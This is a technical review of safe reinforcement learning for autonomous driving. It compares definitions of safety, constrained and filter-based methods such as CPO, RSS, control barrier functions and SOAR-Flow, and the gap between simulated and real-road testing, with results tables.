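Papers on safe RL use the word "safe" for at least four different claims. The table applies each of them to those 100,000 episodes.

| Claim | Condition | What it still permits |
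|---|---|---|
| Safe on average | Expected collisions per episode ≤ 0.01 throughout training | About 1,000 collisions |
| Safe with high probability | At least a 95% chance of no collision in the whole run | Any number of collisions in one run out of 20 |
| Safe at every step | No collision at any step | None |
| Safe only after training | Expected collisions per episode ≤ 0.01 for the final policy | Any number in training, then one per 100 drives |

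A Lagrangian method aims at safety after training, and only on average. CPO aims at safety on average during training too.

A claim about probability must also state the period it covers. If the chance of finishing one episode without a collision is 99%, the chance of finishing all 100,000 without one is practically zero. For a 95% chance of no collisions in the whole run, the risk per episode has to be about one in two million, some 20,000 times lower than the 1% in this example.

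An average also does not show where the crashes happen. If 99% of routes are easy and the car crashes every time on the remaining 1%, it still meets the limit. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists methods that use *Conditional Value at Risk*, the average over only the worst outcomes. In this example, the average over the worst 1% of episodes is one collision per episode. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes Feasible Actor-Critic, which instead gives each state its own multiplier λ(s), so safe driving on an empty road can't offset danger at a junction. The multipliers still only penalize unsafe actions and do not physically prevent them.

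### Collisions during and after training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) applied CPO to driving in a very simple simulation. Four cars shared one policy and explored different stretches of road. If one car's data yielded no permissible policy update, that data was used to train the critics but not the policy.

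In the first task, the policy steered at a constant 50 km/h and received only the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. In five runs, all the cars stayed in their lane throughout training except those trained with plain PPO, which left it several times. In the second task, one policy controlled the acceleration of three cars on fixed tracks at a junction. Each collision added 50 points to the cost, and the limit was 5, which amounts to roughly one collision in ten attempts, ignoring the discount. Wen and colleagues report the average cost, not the number of collisions. CPO and their own method held the average near the limit, while plain PPO ended at about 30. They describe staying near the limit as the ideal result because crossing quickly conflicts with crossing safely.

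*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tries to make the penalty respond sooner. It keeps the usual limit on the cost of a whole episode and adds a network that predicts whether the next five states will be safe under rules for speed, heading and time to collision. The two constraints have separate multipliers. The policy trained for 10 million steps in MetaDrive, and the table shows its results on 20 new maps. Each collision or departure from the lane adds 1 to the cost.

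| Method | Reached the destination | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.29 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

The constraints removed most of the cost, but the best policy still had more than one collision or lane departure per drive. Hu and colleagues published curves of the cost during training but no totals. PPO's cost stayed above 10 per episode throughout, while their own method's cost soon fell to a low level. The network that evaluates the next five states also learns from trajectories that entered danger, so it cannot prevent the first of these.

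*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives collision rates in both phases for several methods trained in CARLA to choose between speeding up, slowing down, holding speed and changing lane. The roads were highways, but the car's top speed was only 36 km/h, and the policies received exact positions instead of camera images. One method used a Lagrangian. Yan and colleagues' own method used a safety filter, which discards any action that would leave too little distance to brake. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

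| Task | Plain RL, training | Lagrangian, training | Lagrangian, afterwards | Filter, training | Filter, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road | 100% | 10.5% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Joining the highway | 100% | 15.4% | 42.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaving the highway | 100% | 81.4% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-lane road, other cars cutting in | 100% | 20.8% | 62.1% | 0% | 7.1% |

Training lasted 500,000 steps, with at most 320 steps per episode, or at least 1,560 episodes. The Lagrangian method therefore had at least 160 collisions during training on the two-lane road and about 1,270 when leaving the highway. It made training much safer than plain RL in most tasks, but it did not reliably produce a safe policy. When joining the highway, plain RL crashed in only 2.7% of drives after training, far less often than the Lagrangian policy.

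The filter's zeros are impressive, but the last row is a reason for caution. In traffic where cars cut in, the method had no collisions during training but crashed in 7% of drives afterwards, which should not happen. The paper also defines its training measure in two ways.

Tetteh and Fleming's tests of PPO-Lagrangian in MetaDrive also show how far a final policy can exceed its cost limit, which was 25 per episode. In the hardest of three settings, the trained policies' cost exceeded 100 in 31.6% of episodes, so their average cost was above 31 even if every other episode had zero cost. The policies had trained for a million steps, a tenth of Hu and colleagues' total, and the test scenes came from the same pool as the training scenes.

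The researchers then tried to supply the missing early warning with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a sentence. Images matching descriptions of good driving earned extra reward, and those matching descriptions of danger could raise the multiplier. In the hardest setting, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell to 19.4%, but in the easiest it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. The warnings do not explain the improvement. In a racing simulator, the team checked the 40 steps before each collision and found that no CLIP score rose and that the effect on the multiplier was negligible.

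Part of the improvement may come from driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes in the hardest setting had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes the same effect in a policy trained with a plain collision penalty, which had a low collision rate in training because it hardly moved. Cost figures are therefore hard to interpret without the distance driven.

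### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

Improving the multiplier can't remove the need for a first collision, because a policy's experience can't show whether an action it has never tried in a given situation is harmless or fatal. Trying the action will cause a crash if it is fatal, but a policy that never tries it can't learn what it would have gained if it is harmless. At the first step of training every action is untried, and even braking can be dangerous with a lorry close behind.

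A safety guarantee therefore requires knowing in advance either how the car and its surroundings behave, or a region that is certainly safe and a rule for extending it.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, built their definition of safety on being able to return. Most theories of exploration assume that any state can be reached from any other, so that every mistake can be put right. A crashed helicopter breaks this assumption. Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that someone recalls the explorer at a random time T, when it is in state s_T. An exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy π_r for which

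E[ P( reach s₀ from s_T by following π_r ) ] ≥ p

where s₀ is the starting state. The average runs over where the explorer might be at time T and over a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work.

A single return policy must work in all these possible worlds. Suppose the way back is to the left in half of them and to the right in the other half. A way back exists in every world, but an explorer that does not know which direction is correct has only a 50% chance of taking it.

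Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Their program averages over the possible worlds and subtracts a penalty wherever the belief is uncertain. It first finds the best return policy, then the most informative exploration that still meets the level p. The stricter condition can rule out safe trips, but it never allows one that is unsafe under the belief.

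They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to get out. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
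|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety condition learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. But requiring a 100% chance of safety ruled out all exploration, and the 98% guarantee relied on a height map made from orbit, so it fails if the map is wrong.

This definition fits city traffic less well. A car can injure a cyclist and still be able to return to where it started, so collisions would have to count as states from which it cannot return. The belief would also have to cover what other road users might do, which no map shows.

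*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds the assumption that a *Gaussian process* can model the unknown terrain. This is a statistical model in which nearby points tend to have similar values, so measurements in one place help predict the places around it. The rover starts from a safe set and enlarges it when the model's predictions are certain enough and the rover can also get back. In a smaller Martian simulation, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, while a version that did not check for a way back quickly got stuck. The method keeps the rover safe with high probability, but only if the terrain is as smooth as the model assumes.

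With still stronger assumptions, an agent can learn without ever violating a safety limit. Suppose a test car braking from 20 km/h stops 8 metres short of a barrier, and its stopping distance is known to grow by at most 1 metre for each extra km/h. The car is then certain to stop in time from 27 km/h, so it can try that speed, measure the new margin and continue from there. This works only with a safe first trial, exact measurements and a correct limit on how fast conditions change. A patch of ice would make that limit wrong, and a pedestrian hidden behind a van would make the measured margin wrong.

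The safe-distance rule of Yan and colleagues draws on the same kind of knowledge. It uses exact positions, a reaction time and both cars' maximum braking, so it can rule out hitting a braking car even if the policy has never hit one. In tests after training, nearly all the collisions happened when other cars forced their way into the lane, which a braking-distance rule only partly covers.

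## Filters that block unsafe actions

A limit on average cost changes the policy only after it has done something costly. A safety filter works earlier, between the policy's decision and the car's controls. One environment step with a filter runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as pulling out to pass a parked van.
2. A model predicts where the car and the other road users could be over the next few seconds.
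3. If every predicted outcome meets the safety condition, the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes another action.
4. The car carries out the result, and the learning algorithm records what happened.

A filter has to predict more than one step ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The filter should pass an action only if a safe action will still be available in every state that might follow. If at least one action passes at the start and the model covers everything that can happen, the car stays safe whatever the policy proposes, so even a policy with random weights could explore without crashing.

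Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe three ways to deal with unsafe actions:

- **Replacement** substitutes an emergency manoeuvre or a random action that has passed the check.
- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one.
- **Masking** removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. This is simple for a short list such as "brake" or "change lane" but harder for continuous steering.

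On a pendulum and a simulated drone, all three methods kept the system safe throughout training. Replacement gave the best average performance across five RL algorithms.

### What a filter needs in advance

Filters differ mainly in how they decide that an action is safe, and so in what their designers have to supply.

| Kind of filter | What it checks | What designers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Logical shield | Can the car still obey the rules, whatever happens next? | Formal rules and a finite model of the surroundings |
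| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Is the car keeping the required distance? | Reaction time and limits on braking and acceleration |
| Reachable sets | Could the car and another road user occupy the same place? | Limits on how each road user can move |
| Control barrier function | Is the safety margin shrinking too fast? | A formula for the margin and a model of the car |

#### Logical shields

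Alshiekh and colleagues write safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car never crosses the line while the light is red". A program then treats driving as a game in which, each turn, the surroundings make any move the model allows and the car responds. The program finds all states from which the car can obey the rules forever, and a filter called a shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

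The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that could happen in the real surroundings. It must also be small because, as Krasowski and colleagues note, the work of building a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. Ten vehicles with 100 possible positions and 10 speeds each have 10³⁰ joint states.

#### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

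Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces this search with fixed distances and prescribed responses. A car following another in the same lane must keep a gap of at least

d = max( 0, vᵣt + ½at² + (vᵣ + at)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B) )

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's reaction time. The formula covers cases in which the rear car accelerates at up to a until it reacts and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at up to B.

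If both cars drive at 50 km/h, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required gap is 23 metres. The rule is quick to compute and easy to inspect, but the gap depends on the chosen limits. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to 9 metres.

#### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time. The filter computes these sets for the car and nearby road users, and enlarges them to allow for errors in the model. It allows a plan if the car's set never overlaps the others and the plan ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

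The set of positions a pedestrian could reach grows quickly. Someone who can move at 2 m/s could be anywhere within 3 metres after 1.5 seconds. A filter that allows for all these positions would slow the car for almost everyone near the kerb, so designers usually add assumptions about when people will stay on the pavement.

Computing the largest possible safe set exactly is even harder. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the standard method does not scale beyond six continuous variables. Describing just two cars requires eight: two position coordinates, a heading and a speed for each car.

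#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the boundary. For a car that chooses a new action at each step, the usual condition is

hₜ₊₁ ≥ r·hₜ, with r between 0 and 1

With r = 0.9, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step, so the car must approach the boundary more and more slowly. If the proposed action u_RL breaks the condition, the filter chooses the action u that minimises ‖u − u_RL‖² among those that satisfy it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the smallest change that keeps the safety margin.

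Finding a suitable h is difficult, particularly around moving obstacles. For a car, the distance to an obstacle is a poor choice. At 20 steps a second and r = 0.9, a car 20 metres away would be allowed to close 2 metres in one step, a speed of 40 m/s. One step later the limit would be 36 m/s, so the car would have to brake at 80 m/s², roughly ten times what its tyres can achieve. The margin therefore has to include the stopping distance.

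### SOAR-Flow: improving a driving policy under a filter

*Beyond Safe Execution*, published in October 2026, combines a barrier filter with RL in a method called SOAR-Flow. The policy starts by imitating recorded driving. It then chooses a target point up to 10 metres ahead and up to 3.7 metres to either side. A controller steers towards this point using *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans a short series of controls, carries out the first and plans again.

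Before the car moves, the filter examines the path the controller would take. Every predicted step must satisfy

hⱼ(next step) ≥ rⱼ·hⱼ(this step)

for each barrier j, and the path must end in a region where a backup controller can keep the car. If the path fails, the filter searches for another target, such as one that leads around the obstacle.

RL then improves the policy with three additions:

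- **A smoother calibrated critic.** Cal-QL, described earlier, stops pushing a value down abruptly once it falls below the recorded return b. SOAR-Flow's critic predicts an average return Q and a standard deviation σ, and varies the push in proportion to Φ((Q − b)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The push is at 84% of full strength when Q is one standard deviation above b, 50% at b and 16% one standard deviation below.
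- **Learning from corrections.** Where the filter changed an action, the policy learns to imitate the corrected one. Where it did not, the policy follows the critic.
- **Predicting future corrections.** Another network estimates how often the filter will step in later. The policy learns to avoid actions that lead to corrections, such as entering a gap too fast. As predicted corrections become rarer, this guidance and the imitation of corrected actions both lose weight.

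#### What the theorem guarantees

The real car never moves exactly as the model predicts. Suppose the error costs at most e of safety margin per step. Then h₁ ≥ rh₀ − e and h₂ ≥ r²h₀ − re − e. Continuing in this way gives the bound proved in *Beyond Safe Execution*:

hₜ ≥ rᵗh₀ − e(1 − rᵗ)/(1 − r)

With r = 0.9, an initial margin of 2 metres and an error of up to 5 centimetres per step, the bound is 2.5 × 0.9ᵗ − 0.5 metres.

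| Step | Time at 20 steps a second | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 2.00 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 0.98 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.37 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.01 m |
| 16 | 0.8 s | −0.04 m |

From step 16 (0.8 seconds), the theorem no longer rules out a collision. This worst case assumes that the car approaches as fast as the filter allows and that every error reduces the distance further, so a real car may well stay clear. The bound never falls below −0.5 metres, so designers could restore the guarantee by adding half a metre to the margin. With a perfect model, e is zero and the bound stays positive.

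The theorem also requires the car to start in the safe region and the filter to find a permissible action at every step. It applies only at the moments when the filter checks the car.

#### Results in simulation

The researchers trained each version in MetaDrive five times, for one million steps each time. They then tested the learned policies with the tracking controller but without the barrier filter. The fixed controller in the table uses MPC with a barrier filter and does not learn.

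| Version | Return | Safe arrivals | Training cost | Actions the filter corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller | 350.0 | 100% | – | – |
| Imitation only | 309.1 | 70% | – | 3.3% |
| RL guided by the critic alone | 278.2 | 42% | 18.22 | 37.1% |
| SOAR-Flow without learning from corrections | 335.8 | 86% | 2.26 | 5.0% |
| SOAR-Flow without predicting corrections | 341.6 | 92% | 1.32 | 2.0% |
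| Complete SOAR-Flow | 352.3 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.7% |

The version guided by the critic alone drove worse than the imitation policy it started from. Its return fell from 309.1 to 278.2, and the filter corrected more than a third of its actions. A filter can limit the damage from a bad policy during training without improving the policy.

SOAR-Flow's training cost was about a hundred times lower, but not zero. These costs are not simple collision counts, because whole-number counts from five runs would average to a multiple of 0.2. The improvement over the fixed controller was less than 1%, and the researchers used the same 20 scenes for online training and testing. The experiment is better evidence that RL can repair a weak imitation policy than that it can outperform a good controller.

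#### Results on a ground vehicle

The uncrewed ground vehicle mentioned earlier trained under the same kind of filter. Human demonstrations showed it how to pass an obstacle on either side. It continued learning on two courses. One had a demonstrated route blocked, and the other was a figure of eight around two obstacles. A third course, a right-angle bend with two obstacles, was reserved for testing. The table gives the share of 20 test runs in which the vehicle arrived safely.

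| Course | Fixed controller | Imitation only | Another RL method | SOAR-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked route | 100% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Figure of eight | 95% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Held-out bend | 85% | 55% | 90% | 95% |

On the held-out bend, the fixed controller failed in three of 20 runs despite using the same kind of filter. In one recorded failure, it hit the second obstacle. The researchers attribute SOAR-Flow's advantage to keeping enough room for the next manoeuvre. Its lead on this course was only two runs, which could easily be chance, but the failures show that a filter's mathematical guarantee does not necessarily hold on a real vehicle.

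### Where the guarantees break in a city

#### Road users the filter does not detect

Krasowski and colleagues assume that the filter receives the complete state of the scene. On a real street, it receives the output of a perception system. If the filter and the policy depend on the same faulty detection, the filter will not block the policy's mistake.

*AUTOAGENTO* (2026) combines a trained driving policy with a separate detector, rule-based path checks and a language model that selects recovery manoeuvres. The policy does not learn during the tests, which use difficult CARLA routes.

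| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With rule-based checks | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With improved detection as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Complete system with exact scene information | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The checks prevented nearly four fifths of collisions, and better detection halved the rest. Replacing the complete system's detections with exact information from the simulator raised the success rate by another 7 percentage points. The car still had about one collision every nine routes, so better perception alone would not prevent every collision. Recovery manoeuvres led to more collisions than braking because they kept the car moving past obstacles.

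No detector can find a person who is completely hidden behind a van. A filter can assume that someone might step out, but the car would then have to drive very slowly beside a row of parked vans. If the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop within 10 metres from 38 km/h, within 5 metres from 25 km/h and within 2 metres from 15 km/h. If the filter doesn't make this assumption, it can't guarantee that the car will avoid a hidden pedestrian.

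#### People who break the assumed rules

Many driving filters are designed to guarantee what Krasowski and colleagues call *legal safety*, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as safety violations. This definition makes a proof possible, but the guarantee does not protect a passenger from a driver who runs a red light.

The 23-metre gap in the RSS example depends on the specific assumption that the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If that car instead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the car behind needs 35 metres.

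A simpler traffic model can fail even when everyone obeys the law. *A Safe and Efficient Self-evolving Algorithm for Decision-making and Control* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built safety constraints into the part of the policy that computes the controls. Training on a simulated highway caused no collisions and took the equivalent of less than ten minutes of driving. But the traffic model assumes other vehicles keep a constant speed. If a car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², it will be 12 metres behind its predicted position after two seconds.

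#### No safe action

Other drivers can also put the car in a state where the filter cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision. In the RSS example, if another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, the car is 13 metres short of the required gap. It can brake to restore the gap, but until then it could hit the other car if that driver brakes hard.

When a new plan fails the safety check, an MPC filter can carry out the rest of the last plan that passed, since that plan ended in a safe state. This works only while the surroundings still match the prediction used to make that plan. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the safety guarantee for this kind of filter when obstacles move and the safe end region changes with time.

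Stopping is the usual last resort. *AUTOAGENTO* avoided some collisions by stopping, because it found no acceptable way past. Oh and colleagues define a stationary robot as safe in their simulated tasks, but that assumption doesn't hold for a car stopped in the middle of a junction.

#### Between two checks

A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between checks if the filter runs ten times a second, and 0.7 metres if it runs twenty times. A car and a cyclist crossing at right angles can therefore touch at the corners between two checks, even if there is a gap between them at both.

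Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *CBF-RL* that a barrier rule designed for continuous motion can be applied to a simulation that moves in steps, with an error that shrinks as the steps become shorter. They recommend steps of about 0.01 seconds or less. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 centimetres in 0.01 seconds.

The more often a filter checks actions, the less time it has to compute each check. The language model in *AUTOAGENTO* takes on the order of seconds to choose a recovery manoeuvre, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. The model can help a car that has already stopped, but emergencies need a faster mechanism.

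### How filtering changes what the policy learns

#### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the policy proposes steering of 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.2, and the car then earns 1 point. The learning algorithm has to decide which action earned it. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

| What the algorithm records | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Proposed action, 0.8, with 1 point | Fits on-policy methods such as PPO, but rewards an unsafe proposal |
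| Proposed action, 0.8, with 1 point minus a penalty | Discourages proposals that need correction |
| Executed action, 0.2, with 1 point | Describes what really happened, but suits off-policy methods such as SAC better than PPO |
| Both the penalised proposal and the executed action | Teaches what to avoid and what worked |

SOAR-Flow trains its critic on the executed action, because that action produced the reward and the next state. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that adding a penalty whenever the filter intervened improved training.

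The kind of correction also affects exploration. If 40% of a policy's proposals are unsafe, projection moves all of them to the edge of the safe set. The car then performs borderline manoeuvres far more often than the policy proposed them and gets less varied experience of ordinary safe ones.

#### Dependence on corrections

A policy that always trains with a filter may never learn to avoid danger by itself. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The filter used MPC, and the reward included the penalty

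α‖u_proposed − u_corrected‖²

so larger corrections cost more. The best possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The policy that flew best with the filter was almost useless without it. Raising the penalty weight to 10 removed nearly all of this dependence and reduced performance only slightly, although even these policies broke limits without the filter. The limits concerned position, speed and tilt, and the desired path extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so most violations were not crashes. Some violations remained even with the filter because the researchers had relaxed the constraints so that the filter could always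 find a solution.

Together with the penalty and safe starting states, filtering also sped up learning. The drone reached 80% of its final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training needed. Each simulated step took about five times as long to compute, so the saving in computing time was smaller. Trading more computation for fewer steps is more attractive on a real vehicle, where steps are slow and mistakes are expensive.

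*CBF-RL* found the same dependence in a simple navigation task with obstacles. The table shows the success rate over 1,000 random test layouts.

| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained only with a filter did worse, once the filter was removed, than one trained with no safety measure. Adding a reward that penalised actions the filter had to correct removed most of the policy's dependence on the filter. Training with the reward alone produced nearly the same final success rate, so the filter was mainly useful for preventing collisions during training.

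Yang, Werner and colleagues use this result to argue for running the trained policy without a filter, and their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs that way. The argument is weaker for a car. Removing the filter raised the failure rate in the navigation task from 1.0% to 7.3%. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the filter even when training has made the policy less dependent on it.

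#### Excessive caution

Huang and colleagues warn that fixed or overly conservative safety rules can restrict exploration. A filter with such rules can leave the policy less capable, as can a safety driver who takes over too early.

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter can, in principle, avoid this loss. Such a filter changes an action only if that action could take the car out of the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained. It leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe, so the best return under the filter equals the best return that any safe policy could achieve.

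The proof assumes that training starts in a safe state, that the environment follows fixed rules and that a perfect filter exists. It covers the final result, not the speed of learning. Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated wheeled robot on two tasks, with five training runs each. A filter that simulated the robot's future before every action allowed no violations. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or CPO, the constrained method from the previous section. Both filtered policies performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

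City driving is much further from the perfect case. In *AUTOAGENTO*'s comparison on 160 routes, adding RSS-based braking raised the driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but lowered the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%. An MPC filter that could adjust only speed lowered that share to 48.8%. In one recorded case, this filter braked for an obstacle and then waited until time ran out, whereas the complete *AUTOAGENTO* system found a checked path around the obstacle.

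The policy in that comparison had never trained with any of these filters. The drone experiment suggests that training with one could recover some of the lost performance, because the policy would learn to approach obstacles in ways that leave a route the filter accepts. But if the filter rejects every route past a double-parked van, more training will only teach the car to wait behind it.

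## What would show that the trained policy is safe on the road

A policy can crash in simulation as often as training requires, but its developers then have to show that what it learned also works on a real street. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulated test can mislead them. If the simulator is easier to drive in than the real world, failures that would happen on the road never appear, and the resulting *false confidence* can put a dangerous car on the road. If the policy fails only because of a flaw in the simulator, the test produces a *false alarm*, which wastes engineers' time.

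### How a simulator differs from a street

An end-to-end policy drives from camera images, so any difference between rendered and real images can change its behavior. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, leaves out CARLA benchmarks because their game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator.

**Vehicle dynamics.** Fast simulators often move the car with a *kinematic bicycle model*, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one and assumes that tyres never slip. DriveRL trained with such a model. A real car slides on wet roads, and its brakes respond after a delay. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops from 50 km/h in about 14 metres. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres, and a delay of 0.2 seconds adds nearly 3 more.

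The controller between the policy and the wheels can also cause failures. When Gao and colleagues sent their openpilot-based policy's plans straight to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes. The controller steered as sharply as needed to reach each planned position, so when a plan required more braking than the car could deliver, it turned the wheel instead. Converting the plans into paths with realistic speeds and limited curvature stopped the spinning. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also traces some closed-loop failures to physically implausible plans, and corrects the plans without retraining the policy.

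According to *DriveZero*, neither replayed nor rule-following traffic responds as real drivers do. Its developers therefore used self-play to train the version of DriveRL that they put on real roads, although self-play brought little benefit on nuPlan. *DriveZero* attributes this to the benchmark's rule-following vehicles, which do not reward more natural interaction. That explanation is plausible, but it means nuPlan cannot show whether self-play made the car safer around people.

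These errors are harder to notice when developers train and test a policy in the same simulated world. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* describes a video generator intended for both purposes. A policy that has learned to exploit an error in such a generator will pass the test because of the same error.

Research on the gap between simulation and reality seldom measures the outcomes that matter most for safety, such as collisions. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compare sensor data or perception, but only 34 report safety outcomes and only 13 deal with transferring a driving policy or control model to a physical vehicle. Even when simulated images are more realistic, the car may still not crash in the same places in simulation as on the road.

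### Do simulated failures happen on a real car?

To find out, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a digital copy of a small indoor car and its tracks. They tested an end-to-end network, trained by imitation on real camera images, and a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor. Each drove in four setups:

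- entirely in simulation
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data
- with the real car receiving real sensor data into which the program had inserted virtual objects
- entirely in reality

The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a departure from the track.

| System and course | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
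| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

On the hard course, the end-to-end network failed every run in simulation but completed every run in reality. In the unfamiliar room, it completed every run in simulation and failed every run in reality. The false failures on the hard course persisted when the real car was given simulated images but disappeared with mixed images, so the images were probably the cause. Perception also explains the modular system's failures. When the researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality.

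The simulated car also moved inaccurately. With the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% too far, and its left turns were 45% too tight. At walking pace, these errors mattered less than those in the images, but they might matter more for a full-size car braking on a wet road. There were few runs, and the network had learned from real images, so it was the simulated ones that were unfamiliar, whereas a policy trained in simulation has to cope with unfamiliar real images.

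*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) searched for dangerous situations in simulation, then staged some of them on a test track with a car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In eight track runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation, the car broke the safety condition five times. In one run it braked for a hesitating pedestrian, crept forward several times and then hit the pedestrian figure.

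Simulation found real weaknesses, but with only eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that also occur on the track could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. Repeating simulated failures on a track mainly reveals false alarms. To find dangers that the simulation missed, researchers also have to stage scenarios that the policy handled well in simulation. One of these produced a near miss, with a smallest distance of 1.94 metres instead of the predicted 5.85. In another, the smallest distance varied between 3 and 14 metres from run to run, so a single successful track test is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

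### Why scores on recordings are weak evidence

Much research avoids closed-loop testing because scoring plans on recordings takes little compute and is repeatable. NAVSIM, for example, scores each four-second plan separately. Its second version adds starting points near the human driver's path, but *LaWanle* notes that the images for these are rendered in advance, so the model never receives an image that results from its own plan.

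Gao and colleagues compared several planners on NAVSIM and on two closed-loop tests, NVIDIA's AlpaSim and Odyssey, which has longer routes. Both closed-loop tests use reconstructed streets. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Planner | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey | Practised in AlpaSim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 24.4 | No |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 36.2 | No |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 13.6 | No |
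| Challenge organisers' model | 88.6 | 0.774 | 55.2 | Yes |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 49.4 | Yes |

The two planners with the lowest NAVSIM scores drove best in closed loop, but they had been trained in AlpaSim's reconstructed streets, while the other three had no earlier exposure to such images. Among those three, the AlpaSim ranking matches NAVSIM's. The comparison shows that a NAVSIM score does not capture the benefit of closed-loop training, but it does not show that the score is meaningless. Gao and colleagues calculate no correlation from so few models.

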